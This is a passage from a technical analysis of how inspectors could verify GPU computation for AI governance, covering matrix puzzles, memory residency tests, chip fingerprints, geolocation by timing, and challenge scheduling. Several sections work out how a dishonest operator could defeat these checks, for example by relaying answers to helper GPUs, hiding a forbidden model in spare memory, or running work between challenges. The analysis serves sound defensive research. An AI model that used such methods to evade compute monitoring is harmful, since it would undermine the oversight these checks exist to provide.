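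After *k* rounds with fresh vectors, a wrong product passes with probability at most 2^−*k*. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, for a bound of 1 in 32. That is rather high for a check with legal consequences, but 20 rounds would bring it below one in a million. Choosing the entries of *r* from more than two values also lowers the chance of missing an error. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a version that draws them from all the remainders modulo a prime *p*, which cuts that chance to at most 1/*p* per vector.

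In that version, the verifier also fixes the claimed product before it draws the secret vectors. The order matters because the probabilities hold only if the prover commits to C without knowing *r*. Sending the hash of C first, as suggested above to save time, would also ensure this.

Each round needs three products of a matrix and a vector. For matrices of the size in the experiment, five rounds take about 32 billion operations, some 2,200 times fewer than the full multiplication. The saving in time is smaller. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out that memory speed limits such checks on an H100, because the matrices are far too large for its 50 MB cache. Reading A, B and C once, about 8.6 GB, takes around 3 milliseconds, whereas the multiplication takes at least 71. A verifier with one H100 could therefore check a couple of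 dozen products in the time it takes to compute one. It could check even more puzzles in the time it takes to solve one, because it checks only the winning product of each.

Freivalds' check gives only a pass or a fail. It does not locate the error, so a verifier cannot use it to tell a single corrupted number from a product that nobody computed.

### Rounding errors

GPUs usually do AI work in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. The two sides of Freivalds' check add numbers in different orders, so they round differently and rarely match exactly, even if the product is correct. Recomputing the product and comparing every bit is also unreliable. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) reports that the same job gives results with different bits on different GPUs.

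Monfared and colleagues mention two remedies. The verifier can accept small differences, or the puzzle can use modular arithmetic so that the two sides' results match exactly.

A verifier that accepts small differences has to set a tolerance. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) sets it at three times the typical difference that correct products show on the device in question. In one example, a corrupted product differed by 2.01 × 10⁻³, over three times the tolerance of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) also calibrates its tolerance on GPUs known to be honest, and uses a variant of Freivalds' check suited to floating-point numbers. A verifier with no trusted access to the prover's GPUs would have to calibrate on its own sample of the same GPU model.

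If the verifier's tolerance for numerical error is loose enough to accept 8-bit results in place of 16-bit ones, an accepted answer establishes only about half as much computing power, because an H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. A tight tolerance avoids this, since *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* found that an 8-bit floating-point product exceeded the tolerance for higher precision. But a tolerance that is too tight also rejects honestly computed results.

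*Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) makes this trade-off explicit by first limiting how often a test may reject a correct program, then measuring how many faulty programs the test catches. It also notes that on real hardware a fixed input produces fixed rounding errors. An honest GPU that fails on one pair of matrices may therefore fail on the same pair again, so a retest should use new matrices.

Any tolerance also means that several slightly different matrices count as correct answers to the same task. This makes the number of hashes a prover has tried a less reliable guide to the number of products it has computed, which the puzzle is supposed to measure.

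Using integers would solve both problems. Pearl's puzzles start from integers between −64 and 64, which tensor cores can multiply directly. Even for matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, the sums fit into 32 bits, so nothing needs rounding and Freivalds' check is exact. The verifier would then measure the GPU's speed on 8-bit integers instead of the 16-bit floating-point numbers common in training, but tensor cores process both.

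### The residency test with a model running

Monfared and colleagues also ran the residency test alongside language models of different sizes, again with 60 GB of challenge data. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in the remaining GPU memory, so part of the challenge data spilled into the host's memory and the answer was noticeably delayed. Smaller models caused less delay.

The gap in response time between data in GPU memory and data in host memory also remained clear when the challenges came from a remote machine, and when responses were faster because software had read the data shortly before the test.

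The gap was over 350 milliseconds. If it was close to that figure, each challenge read only a sample of the data. The bus of an H100 server carries at most about 64 GB per second in each direction, so only about 22 GB could cross it in 350 milliseconds, and all 60 GB would take nearly a second. If only a tenth of the data had left the GPU, the delay might be about 35 milliseconds, which is much closer to ordinary network noise. Monfared and colleagues do not report how the delay grows as more of the data moves.

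The verifier also has to repeat the hash on its own copy of the data to check the digest from each GPU it challenges, because this test has no equivalent of Freivalds' shortcut.

### A model in the spare memory

The residency test covers only the memory that the challenge data fills. On a GPU with 96 GB, such as NVIDIA's H20, 60 GB of challenge data leaves 36 GB free. A model that fits in those 36 GB does not displace the data, so the GPU can still answer challenges from its own memory at the usual speed.

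At two bytes per parameter, 36 GB can hold a model with up to 18 billion parameters, or somewhat fewer after leaving room for working memory. One-byte parameters would double that. Training often needs around 16 bytes per parameter, so a single GPU could train a model of only about 2 billion parameters in the free space. However, developers routinely split a model across many GPUs. The spare memory of 1,000 such GPUs totals 36,000 GB, which is enough in principle to train a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, before counting the intermediate results that training also has to store.

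More challenge data would shrink this space, but a forbidden model can use whatever room the verifier leaves for a permitted one.

A matrix puzzle, by contrast, occupies the compute units but uses little memory. When Basu ran Pearl's puzzles, the GPUs' compute units were 95–100% busy, but the programs used only 2.7 to 3.7 GB of memory. Running both probes at once would therefore load both the memory and the tensor cores, and a model in the spare 36 GB would slow the matrix puzzle if it kept computing. Monfared and colleagues report no experiment that combined the two.

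### Tests on cooperative machines

Monfared and colleagues designed the probes for a verifier who trusts neither the host nor the GPU, but they ran all four on cooperative machines, where they started the language models themselves and used ordinary drivers and firmware. They do not claim full resistance to an adversary. They also report no error rates, so the 1% rates in the sample-size example are only predictions from the exponential model.

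The published times for hash puzzles, delay functions and matrix puzzles are GPU running times, measured by clocks on the tested machines. A remote verifier would have to use its own clock, so its measurements would include network delay. This would hardly matter for a hash puzzle that slows down by 14 seconds, but for a matrix puzzle that slows down by 0.7 seconds, the time needed to transfer a 4.3 GB answer could matter a great deal.

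One also cannot use these results to rank the probes, because the contention experiments used different GPUs and different models. Those for hash puzzles and delay functions ran on a T4, while those for matrix puzzles and the residency test ran on an H100. A language model that uses most of a T4's capacity might use only a small fraction of an H100's.

Despite these gaps, the probes have an advantage over usage readings reported by the machine. Boniardi and colleagues propose verifying AI jobs from a profile of the GPU's memory and processor use, which a program on the worker's machine collects through NVIDIA's nvidia-smi tool as often as every tenth of a second. This profile is far more detailed than a few puzzle times, but its readings come from the driver, which the prover can replace. A replacement driver could report false readings, but it could not make the GPU multiply matrices faster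 than the hardware allows.

### Power, memory and lost output

Monfared and colleagues measured the overhead of each probe over ten minutes while language models were running. Hash puzzles, delay functions and matrix puzzles ran continuously, noticeably increased the GPU's power use and needed their own working memory. Hash puzzles and delay functions also visibly reduced the number of tokens (pieces of text) the models produced per second.

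The residency test had a negligible effect on power and output because the GPU did nothing extra between the randomly timed challenges. However, the challenge data had to stay in memory the whole time, so the finding of negligible lost output applies to models that fit in the remaining memory. An operator who wanted to run a 72-billion-parameter model during the test would have to use another GPU or accept a much slower model.

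The three compute probes detect a workload by competing with it for the GPU, so they also slow it down. A hash puzzle, for example, reveals that TinyLlama is running on the T4, but also slows TinyLlama down. A verifier could test less often to reduce the slowdown, but would then learn nothing about the time between tests.

Using the operator's permitted AI work as the puzzle could avoid this overhead. Cryptographers have designed matrix puzzles for this purpose, called proofs of useful work. The cryptocurrency Pearl is based on one of them, and its promoters said GPUs could run AI models and earn coins with the same calculations.

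Basu found no sign of this in practice. He estimated that Pearl's network had the power of about 320,000 GPUs and did no useful AI computation. The most common mining program appeared to contain no code for running AI models, though he cautioned that his inspection method was not conclusive. Running a model alongside mining would have reduced participants' solving rate by an estimated 10–30%, so they had a financial reason not to.

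Pearl's rules require a correct matrix product but let participants choose the matrices, so the work doesn't have to come from an AI model. Basu wrote a program that multiplied random numbers instead. A pool of participants accepted 44 of its solutions, three from an NVIDIA GPU and 41 from an AMD one. Basu also ran the calculation on an ordinary processor and an Apple chip, though much more slowly.

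A treaty inspector who relied on useful puzzles would have the same difficulty. The matrices could come from the permitted model, a forbidden one or a random number generator, and Freivalds' check would pass all three. To tell them apart, the inspector would need access to the permitted model and its inputs, or a trusted record of them, to know which matrices to expect.

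## Virtual GPUs, substituted chips and answers computed elsewhere

Freivalds' check shows that a matrix product is correct, but not which GPU computed it. The declared H100 may have done the work, or the prover may have passed it to a newer GPU, a cheaper one, or a rented one in another country. To rule out a substitute, the verifier also needs evidence about the machine.

### GPUs that existed only in software

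The easiest evidence to collect is the model name that the machine's software reports, but it can be unreliable. io.net, a marketplace where people rent out their GPUs, ran into this problem in April 2024, after it had promised rewards to suppliers. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that people were offering virtualised GPUs for sale, and that others used leaked user IDs to make non-existent machines appear on io.net's public list. The reported number of machines had passed half a million, of which io.net called 120,000 verified after running tests.

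The company published these figures in reply to critics who doubted how many GPUs it had, so the figures may not be reliable. But the methods Protos describes required control of only a host or a user account, not GPU firmware.

io.net also sets each device a hash puzzle every hour. According to the company's page *proof of work*, the test checks that the device has as much memory as it claims, because GPUs with different amounts of memory can solve puzzles at similar speeds. Suppliers can normally expect up to 15 minutes of load per hour.

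io.net says these puzzles confirm that suppliers are offering real hardware. The puzzles exclude devices with no computing power behind them, but they don't show that every listed device has its own GPU. If a test takes 15 minutes and io.net tests devices at different times, one GPU could pass the test for four devices every hour. io.net does not say whether it tests all devices at once.

### Rounding errors that reveal the model

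A more reliable way to identify a GPU is to check how it rounds numbers. Suppose a machine adds 100.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and rounds to a whole number after each addition. It gets 102 if it adds them from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. GPUs keep far more digits, but different GPU models and software versions add numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly.

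Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, used such differences to identify which GPU was running an AI model. Their method is meant for customers who pay for an H100 but may be getting something cheaper. They also mention resellers that pass requests to another provider and sell the answers as their own, which is a commercial form of relay.

One of their methods alters an image until it lies on the border between two labels, so that a tiny numerical difference changes the model's answer. For example, one model labels an image a frog when it computes with 16-bit numbers and a plane when it uses 8-bit integers. The researchers could make images that distinguished an H100 from an RTX 8000, an older workstation GPU. This method did not work well for language models, so for those they trained a classifier on the scores that the model gives to possible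 next words, and looked for patterns in the individual bits.

When the researchers had their own copy of the AI model, they identified real GPUs with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. When they could only send requests and read the answers, their accuracy was at most three times that of random guessing. With ten equally likely GPUs, that would be at most 30%.

Neither method could distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, because the two cards do the arithmetic, including rounding, in the same way. A memory challenge could tell them apart, because the RTX 8000 has 48 GB of memory and the RTX 2080 Ti has 11 GB.

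Monfared and colleagues propose using rounding errors to stop a prover from moving the residency test to another type of GPU. The GPU runs a fixed series of calculations, and a hash of the resulting rounding errors becomes the key it uses to scramble all the challenge data in its memory. A different GPU model would produce a different key and therefore a wrong answer.

The scheme is weak because its calculations and input never change. Every H100 should produce the same key, so a prover who has had access to one H100 could use its key on other hardware. A fresh input for each challenge would help, but rounding follows fixed rules, so another machine could still reproduce the results given enough time. The verifier would have to rely on the deadline to rule out slow imitation. The researchers say the scheme is not a secure binding.

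Honest machines could also fail a fingerprint check. Boniardi and colleagues say that GPU results can vary even on the same hardware and software, because parallel calculations may finish in a different order. A fingerprint must therefore use calculations that always add numbers in the same order, and the verifier must know which software version the prover is using.

Even if all this works, rounding can identify only the GPU's model.

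### Maps of memory delay

To identify an individual chip, a verifier needs something that varies between chips of the same model. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a June 2026 preprint, Faruk Alpay and Taylan Alpay propose using small differences in memory delay. A GPU's multiprocessors are at different distances from its memory controllers, so the same read takes slightly longer from some multiprocessors than from others.

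The program runs on one multiprocessor at a time and measures how long it takes to read from various regions of memory. Each read has to wait for the one before it, so the GPU can't hide the delay by overlapping reads. The result is a latency map, a table with a row for each multiprocessor and a column for each memory region. A customer can run the program on a rented GPU without administrator rights.

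The maps barely changed over six hours. The researchers made 358 of them while keeping an RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell card, under full load. The median variation for a multiprocessor was 0.09 clock cycles, or about 0.025% of the average read time. All the maps came from one session, so they don't show whether a map stays the same after a restart, a driver update or a year of use.

The researchers then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. They removed differences in overall speed from each multiprocessor's row, then matched it with the most similar other row. Every match came from the same GPU, so the reported accuracy was 100%.

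This result is much less impressive than it sounds, because the test involved only two chips, of different models. The RTX 5090 has 170 multiprocessors and the RTX PRO 6000 has 188, so a verifier could have told them apart by counting multiprocessors. The experiment does not show that two RTX 5090s have different maps. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this, and cite earlier work on GPU side channels (information that leaks through timing and similar effects) for the claim that chips of the same model can be distinguished.

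That claim is plausible. Manufacturers switch off faulty multiprocessors, for instance, and the pattern can vary from chip to chip. But a verifier would need tests on many chips of one model to know how often two maps look alike. Among 1,000 GPUs, it could confuse any of 499,500 pairs.

The evidence about the type of GPU is better, because different designs produced clearly different maps:

| GPU | Pattern in the map | Extra delay between groups |
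|---|---|---:|
| V100 | No division into groups | None |
| H200 | Two groups of 66 multiprocessors | 31 cycles |
| B200 | Two groups of 74 multiprocessors | 30 cycles |

The B200 has two groups because it contains two pieces of silicon joined together. The 30-cycle delay is over 300 times the variation the researchers measured on the RTX 5090. However, they tested only one GPU of each type, and similar products may have similar maps. The H100 and H200 use the same chip design with different memory, so the division into two groups would probably not distinguish an H100 from an H200.

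### Why matching hashes do not prove a measurement

Alpay and Alpay package their results in a certificate that contains hashes of the measuring program, its settings, a summary of the results and the raw data. The verifier, which needs no GPU, hashes the files it receives, compares their hashes with those in the certificate, and applies the decision rule to the summary.

If the hashes match, the files have not changed since someone made the certificate. But whoever controls the files can hash invented numbers, and the check will pass even if no GPU took part. The certificate formula also doesn't include a random number from the verifier, so the verifier can't tell from the hashes whether the measurements are new.

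Asking for fresh measurements would not fully solve this. The 30-cycle delay on the B200 lasts 15.5 nanoseconds, far too short to observe over the internet, so the verifier would have to accept the times that the prover's own machine reported. The verifier could ask for ten million reads in a row, which would bring the total delay to 155 milliseconds, but then a faster machine could wait before answering.

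The researchers also argue that a latency map prevents relays, because a GPU elsewhere would have a different map. That would be true if the verifier could measure the map itself, but it can't, so the responder needs only a copy of the right numbers. The prover has to send the map to whoever checks it, whereas a signing key can stay secret while the GPU uses it.

Their threat model treats the cloud provider as the adversary, including one that substitutes another GPU. However, they later limit the guarantee to "cooperative hosts" and say that a host with physical control can refuse to run the program. The certificate could help a customer notice that an otherwise honest provider had moved a job to another type of GPU, but a regulator could not rely on it if the operator had a reason to lie.

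### How far away the responder can be

The time a reply takes gives the verifier evidence that it can measure for itself. Suppose a landmark, meaning a computer at a known location, sends a message and gets a reply after a time ρ. The signal has travelled to the responder and back, so if its speed is *v*, the responder can be no farther away than

*r* = ρ*v* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the responder can be at most about 100 km from the landmark for each millisecond of round-trip time. That distance is the radius of a disk around the landmark, and with several landmarks, the responder must be where all the disks overlap.

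Alpay and Alpay call the signal speed in fibre conservative, but a prover might not use fibre. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, 300 km per millisecond. A strict bound therefore has to allow a distance of 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time.

To locate the B200, the researchers used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices. They received replies through 169 devices and discarded one because its reported time was impossibly short for its registered location. They report that measurements from the other 168 placed the server within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named, and excluded all 11 false locations they tried.

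The closest device had a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives a disk with a radius of 79 km, or about 118 km if signals are assumed to travel at the full speed of light. Overlapping disks can narrow the area further, but the researchers do not explain how they reached 44 km.

The result also depends on the measuring devices. If a prover controlled one of them, or if a device's registered location was wrong, the server could appear to be in the wrong place. Discarding a device that disagrees with 168 others is sensible when the error is accidental, but a verifier who expects deception would want to run its own devices.

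An earlier run on a machine said to be in Sofia was much less precise. It used 30 landmarks, and the smallest disk had a radius of 3,168 km. The paper reports that this excluded 9 of 11 false locations, but its table lists only ten, plus Sofia itself, and the text mentions only one that passed, Reykjavik. The correct count therefore seems to be nine out of ten. Most of the excluded locations were on different continents, so the test was not very demanding.

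Precision depends mainly on having a landmark nearby. For a V100 with fewer landmarks around it, the smallest disk had a radius of 298 km. The researchers placed that machine within 270 km of its stated location and again excluded 11 false locations.

For the B200, the RIPE Atlas devices timed replies from an open port on the server, so they located the server's network connection, not the GPU.

### Why only a fast reply is informative

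A prover can delay a reply but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A reply after 80 milliseconds therefore doesn't show that the machine is far away or outside a forbidden region, because it could have come from the next room.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes methods that convert delays from several landmarks into estimated distances and find the most likely location. It warns that indirect routes and congestion can change the relationship between delay and distance. A dishonest host can also deliberately shift the most likely location by adding a different delay for each landmark, but added delay cannot place the host outside the disks defined by the maximum distances. A verifier facing such a host should therefore use only those maximum distances.

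An honest operator may also want to add delay, to keep a device's exact location private. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure processors for AI hardware, suggests that a device could slow its replies until they only just confirm that it is in the expected region. The report says that locating a device by delay is usually precise only to the level of a country, but can be much more precise if the landmark is close.

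*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes locating the GPU itself by having landmark servers measure how long it takes to reply, with the chip authenticating each reply using its built-in keys.

### Turning timing slack into distance

Honest replies do not all take the same time, so the verifier has to set a deadline later than the fastest one. A prover can use the difference, or slack, to relay messages. If the fastest honest reply takes T_min and the deadline is T, a relay can add a distance *d* each way as long as

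T_min + 2*d*/*v* ≤ T

The greatest distance it can hide is therefore *v*(T − T_min)/2.

In *5G CATS*, Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) use this formula to design a location check for AI chips. They argue that reply times vary too much when replies travel through a host and over the internet, and propose putting a 5G radio and a cryptographic processor in the same package as the GPU. A licensed carrier would run a private 5G cell at each approved site. The verifier would time encrypted replies sent directly from the GPU package to the cell, bypassing the host.

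In their simulation, honest replies over ordinary 5G left 39.28 milliseconds of slack. The device can transmit its reply only in time slots that come every ten milliseconds, and the wait for a slot can hide a small relay delay. For instance, adding 750 km of fibre lengthened the signal's travel time by 7.5 milliseconds but raised the median time by less than 1 millisecond. With a faster type of 5G service, the slack fell to 2.60 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed over 300 km or more.

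| Check | Slack | Distance over fibre | Distance at the full speed of light | Evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| SAGE checksum | 2.3 ms | 230 km | 345 km | Timings on an A100 |
| Fast 5G service | 2.60 ms | 260 km | 390 km | Simulation |
| Ordinary 5G service | 39.28 ms | 3,928 km | 5,892 km | Simulation |
| Residency test with 300 ms to spare | 300 ms | Anywhere on Earth | Anywhere on Earth | Example deadline |

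If the verifier knows the ordinary delay, only the variation in that delay matters here. When Rajaraman and colleagues added 1,000 km of fibre between the verifier and the cell, replies took about 10 milliseconds longer but the slack hardly changed, so the verifier could set the deadline later. But a prover who found a faster route than the one the verifier had measured could use the time saved for a relay.

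Repeated tests can detect shorter relays. The researchers set the deadline so that an honest chip would miss about one round in 1,000, and flagged a chip if it missed nine or more of its last 1,000 rounds. If misses are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged in any given 1,000 rounds. This rule flagged all 20 simulated chips with a 100 km relay and 14 of 20 with a 50 km relay.

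These figures are promising, but they come from simulations with one device in an otherwise empty cell. The researchers tested the deadlines on the same data they used to set them. They also assume that nobody can open the GPU package without damaging it. No existing GPU has the radio, so the scheme could apply only to future chips.

### A helper for the SAGE checksum

SAGE's deadline is 2.3 milliseconds later than the average honest run finishes. Another A100 running at the same speed could therefore answer from up to about 230 km away by fibre, although at that distance it would pass only about half the time because its running time varies. At 115 km it would pass about 90% of the time if the network equipment added no delay. Fibre routes are longer than straight lines, so the straight-line distances would be somewhat shorter.

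A faster helper could be much farther away. If it finished the checksum in 90% of the usual time, it would save 49 milliseconds. With the 2.3 milliseconds of slack added, it could be more than 5,000 km away.

Ivanov and colleagues suggest running fewer passes through the checksum loop, so that a fast helper saves less time than the network adds. With a tenth as many passes, the helper in this example would save only about 5 milliseconds. But a shorter run makes tampering harder to detect. An added instruction would delay the answer by about 0.4 milliseconds instead of 3.6, while the honest runs had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. The verifier could not rely on such a small delay unless shorter runs also varied less.

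Network delay does not prevent a second GPU in the same server from computing the answers. One proposed defense is to test the most powerful GPU first and keep it under the verifier's control while testing the others. This works only if the verifier knows about every GPU the host can reach.

The residency test has a much wider timing gap, so a helper anywhere on Earth could answer in time if the prover had loaded the challenge data onto it at the start. After that, the prover and helper would only have to exchange the random numbers and a short digest.

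### When a few GPUs can answer for many

Relays become more serious when several declared GPUs share the same helper. Suppose a GPU needs *s* seconds to answer one challenge, the deadline is D seconds, and the round trip to the helper takes ρ seconds. If all the challenges arrive together, the helper can answer

*k* = ⌊(D − ρ) / *s*⌋

of them one after another, where the brackets mean rounding down. This assumes that working on several challenges at once gives no advantage.

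For example, if an answer takes 0.1 seconds and the deadline is 0.4 seconds, a GPU in the same building can answer four challenges, so the prover would need only 250 GPUs to answer for 1,000. If the GPUs were 5,000 km away, the round trip by fibre would take 0.05 seconds, leaving each GPU time for three answers, so the prover would need 334.

A tight deadline prevents this sharing. With SAGE's timings, an A100 that receives two challenges at the same moment can finish only one before the deadline. The verifier doesn't even have to send them at exactly the same time. To answer both, the GPU needs 2*s* seconds from the arrival of the first challenge, and the second answer is due D seconds after the second challenge arrives. It can do this only if the gap between the challenges is at least 2*s* − D. For SAGE that is

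2 × 0.4941 − 0.4964 = 0.4918 seconds

So if all the challenges arrive within about 0.49 seconds, each needs its own A100, unless the prover has something faster.

Each GPU also needs a different challenge. If every GPU receives the same random number and holds the same data, one GPU can compute the answer and the host can return copies of it. Giving each GPU its own data makes it even harder for one GPU to answer for several, because the prover has to store every set throughout the test.

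The following table shows the fewest GPUs that could answer for 1,000 declared H100s, assuming the prover's GPUs are all in the same building and at least as fast as the declared ones.

| Challenges | Data held for the test | Fewest GPUs needed |
|---|---|---:|
| The same for every GPU | The same | 1 |
| Different, sent one after another | The same | 1 |
| Different, sent together, with time for four answers | The same | 250 |
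| Different, sent together, with time for one answer | The same | 1,000 |
| Different, sent together, with time for four answers | A separate 60 GB for each GPU | 1,000 with 80 GB of memory, or 334 with 191 GB |

In the last row, an 80 GB GPU has time for four answers but room for only one complete set of data, so the extra time doesn't help. But the B200 that Alpay and Alpay tested has about 191 GB, enough for three sets. The prover might also split a set between GPUs. If the GPUs could still meet the deadline, 750 of them with 80 GB each could hold all 60,000 GB.

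If the data stayed in place, as in Douceur's remedy, the verifier could query the 1,000 sets at different times and still test total memory. But it would learn little about computing speed, because one GPU's compute units could do the work for several sets in turn.

### Making up for a busy GPU

A helper can also do part of the work. In the hash-puzzle experiment, a T4 running TinyLlama solved puzzles at about 57% of its normal rate. An otherwise idle T4 could make up the missing 43% for two such GPUs, with some capacity left. The verifier would then see normal solving times from both declared GPUs, even though each was running a language model.

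This works because a prover can split the independent attempts of a hash puzzle between machines. The prover could also give a helper whole chains of the delay function.

Monfared and colleagues rate the difficulty of outsourcing as high for hash puzzles and the residency test, and medium for matrix puzzles and delay functions. They argue that ordinary processors and specialised mining chips would be inefficient at this work. That argument may be right, but it doesn't apply to another GPU of the same model, which they accept as a helper. The ratings are judgements, since the researchers did not measure how well a prover could outsource any of the four tasks.

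Each reply must depend on something that only the declared GPU has, or another GPU could answer for it. The 5G system uses a separate secret key for each chip. This lets it test thousands of chips at different times, because a chip that finishes its own test early still cannot answer for the next one. As with signed reports, this protection fails if someone extracts the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls key extraction the main security issue for remote location checks.

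## What a GPU can do between challenges

Even if the declared GPU answers every challenge itself, a correct answer is evidence only about the time the GPU spent producing it. The prover may control the scheduling software, which determines what the GPU runs before and after. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In principle, a prover could run forbidden work between challenges, pause it whenever a challenge arrives, and still pass every one.

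### How short the deadline has to be

A challenge can reveal other work only if the prover has no time to clear that work away first. Let *s* be the time needed to suspend the other work, *r* the time needed to restore the state the verifier expects, and D the deadline. The verifier needs

D < *s* + *r*

Adding the time to compute the answer to the right-hand side would be too generous, because a GPU can start computing while the rest of the data is still arriving. The verifier should also treat *s* as close to zero, because a model that is only answering users' requests doesn't change its weights (the numbers that make up the model), so the prover may have nothing to save.

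In the residency test, the GPU's memory should hold 60 GB of random data. Monfared and colleagues estimate the extra delay for displaced data by dividing its size by the bus bandwidth. At PCIe's 64 GB per second, moving all 60 GB takes at least 0.94 seconds. If the deadline were two seconds, the memory could hold something else between challenges and the GPU would still pass.

With a deadline of half a second, the prover could not move all 60 GB over the bus, but it could still move up to 32 GB. A deadline of a tenth of a second would reduce that limit to 6.4 GB. The verifier cannot shorten the deadline indefinitely, because an honest GPU needs time to compute the answer and send it over the network.

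These figures assume that the displaced data is held in the host's memory. A disk is slower. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* gives a rounded disk speed of 10 GB per second for an H100 server, so 60 GB would take six seconds. But NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, carries about 450 GB per second each way on an H100, so the same data could arrive from a neighbouring GPU in 0.13 seconds. Testing the neighbouring GPUs at the same time would help, because their memory would then be full too.

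A solved compute puzzle is evidence only about the time the GPU spent solving it, so it cannot rule out other work between challenges. A model can stay paused in the GPU's memory while the puzzle runs, which leaves almost nothing to restore afterward. Pausing the model takes far less than the 2.26 seconds an H100 needs for an average matrix puzzle.

In Monfared and colleagues' procedure for repeated puzzles, rounds start at fixed intervals, and the verifier sleeps between receiving an answer and starting the next round. If a round began every ten seconds, the average matrix puzzle would occupy the GPU 23% of the time, and the prover would know in advance when the GPU would be free of the puzzle.

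### Fixed, uniform and exponential timing

For the residency test, Monfared and colleagues have the verifier wait a random time between zero and 120 seconds after each challenge, with every value equally likely. They find "no practical advantage" in using exponential waiting times instead, but report no comparison of the two methods.

To compare them, suppose that a violation lasts L seconds, including the time needed to restore the expected state, and that any challenge arriving during it exposes it. The chance of detection depends on when the violation starts.

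| Time between challenges | Violation starts right after a challenge | Violation starts at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at Δ | 0 if L < Δ, otherwise 1 | L/Δ, up to 1 |
| Uniform between 0 and T | L/T, up to 1 | 1 − (1 − L/T)², for L up to T |
| Exponential with mean μ | 1 − e^(−L/μ) | 1 − e^(−L/μ) |

A random moment is more likely to fall within a long wait than a short one, and the uniform formula for a random start accounts for this. The remaining wait *x* has the density 2(T − *x*)/T², and integrating this from 0 to L gives the formula.

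Exponential timing is memoryless, like the solving times of hash puzzles, so it gives the same result in both columns. Under uniform timing, a challenge in the next second is least likely just after the previous one and becomes more likely as the maximum wait approaches.

The next table uses the 120-second maximum, for which the average wait is 60 seconds, and gives the other schedules the same average.

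| Length of violation | Fixed, right after a challenge | Uniform, right after a challenge | Uniform, random start | Exponential, any start |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 s | 0% | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 30 s | 0% | 25% | 44% | 39% |
| 90 s | 100% | 75% | 94% | 78% |
| 120 s | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |

The prover sees each challenge arrive, so it can choose when to start a violation. If it starts a ten-second violation right after a challenge, exponential timing nearly doubles the chance of detection. Monfared and colleagues are right that exponential timing has no advantage if violations start at random moments.

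Over many challenges, the two timing schemes differ in how much hidden work the prover gets done per detection. Suppose the prover runs hidden work for up to *w* seconds after every challenge. With uniform timing, the next challenge interrupts this work with probability *w*/T, and the prover completes *w* − *w*²/2T seconds of it on average. Dividing the average work by the probability gives T − *w*/2 seconds of hidden work per detection, or 115 seconds for *w* = 10. With exponential timing, the figure is 60 seconds for any *w*.

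This matters less if one detection is enough to settle the case. A prover who used the ten seconds after every challenge would face about 60 challenges an hour, and the verifier would have a more than 99% chance of catching it within that hour under either schedule. Over 20 challenges, the chance is 82% with uniform timing and 96% with exponential timing.

The choice of timing matters more if the verifier has to excuse some failures as ordinary faults. Under exponential timing, the share of challenges that detect a violation equals, in the long run, the share of time the GPU spends in violation, so if the verifier excused failures in 5% of challenges, the prover could hide work 5% of the time. Under uniform timing, it could hide work almost 10% of the time.

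Monfared and colleagues prefer uniform timing partly because it avoids long gaps between challenges. With exponential timing, about 14% of waits would exceed 120 seconds. The prover cannot tell in advance which waits will be long, so it cannot plan around them. A verifier that still wants a guaranteed maximum could draw exponential times and send a challenge after five minutes if none had come sooner. That limit would affect fewer than 1% of waits. With any random schedule, the verifier must draw the times on a machine that the prover cannot observe.

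### Carrying SAGE's result into the next job

SAGE, the timed checksum for the A100, finishes its check before the user's program starts. Ivanov and colleagues write that an adversary could take over the GPU at two moments, just before the program begins and after it has finished.

The verification program protects the first moment by calling the user's program directly, as one of its own functions, so there is no separate launch for the GPU's scheduler to redirect.

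In the preprint's design, the verification program is also meant to keep other programs off the GPU while the job runs. It releases only the resources the job needs and occupies the rest with idle threads. The job's threads all wait for one another, so the job would hang if another program were running on the GPU at the same time.

Ivanov and colleagues assume the user does not care what happens on the GPU between the end of a job and the next checksum. That is reasonable for a customer who cares only about correct results, but a treaty inspector is looking for hidden work, which could run between two permitted jobs.

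These safeguards also rely on software that the verifier may not trust. Idle threads keep their place only if the driver and firmware leave them there, and modified versions could suspend the whole program. This doesn't contradict the preprint's claims, because it counts the driver as trusted, but the protection doesn't cover cases where the verifier trusts neither the host nor the GPU. Similarly, the key that SAGE establishes authenticates later messages but doesn't show what the GPU did between them.

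Repeating the checksum often takes a lot of GPU time. In one benchmark in the preprint, the checksum took 757 million clock cycles, while the job itself, multiplying two 6,400 × 6,400 matrices, took 215 million. If a programmer could split a long job into one-minute pieces, a checksum before each piece would use less than 1% of the GPU's time. But the Intel processor in the experiments needed 102 seconds to recompute each answer, so it would fall further behind with each piece.

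### Showing that firmware stays in place

Baker and colleagues discuss chips whose firmware keeps signed records of the models and data they process. If the prover could replace the firmware after one check and restore it before the next, the records would omit whatever happened in between. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to prevent this.

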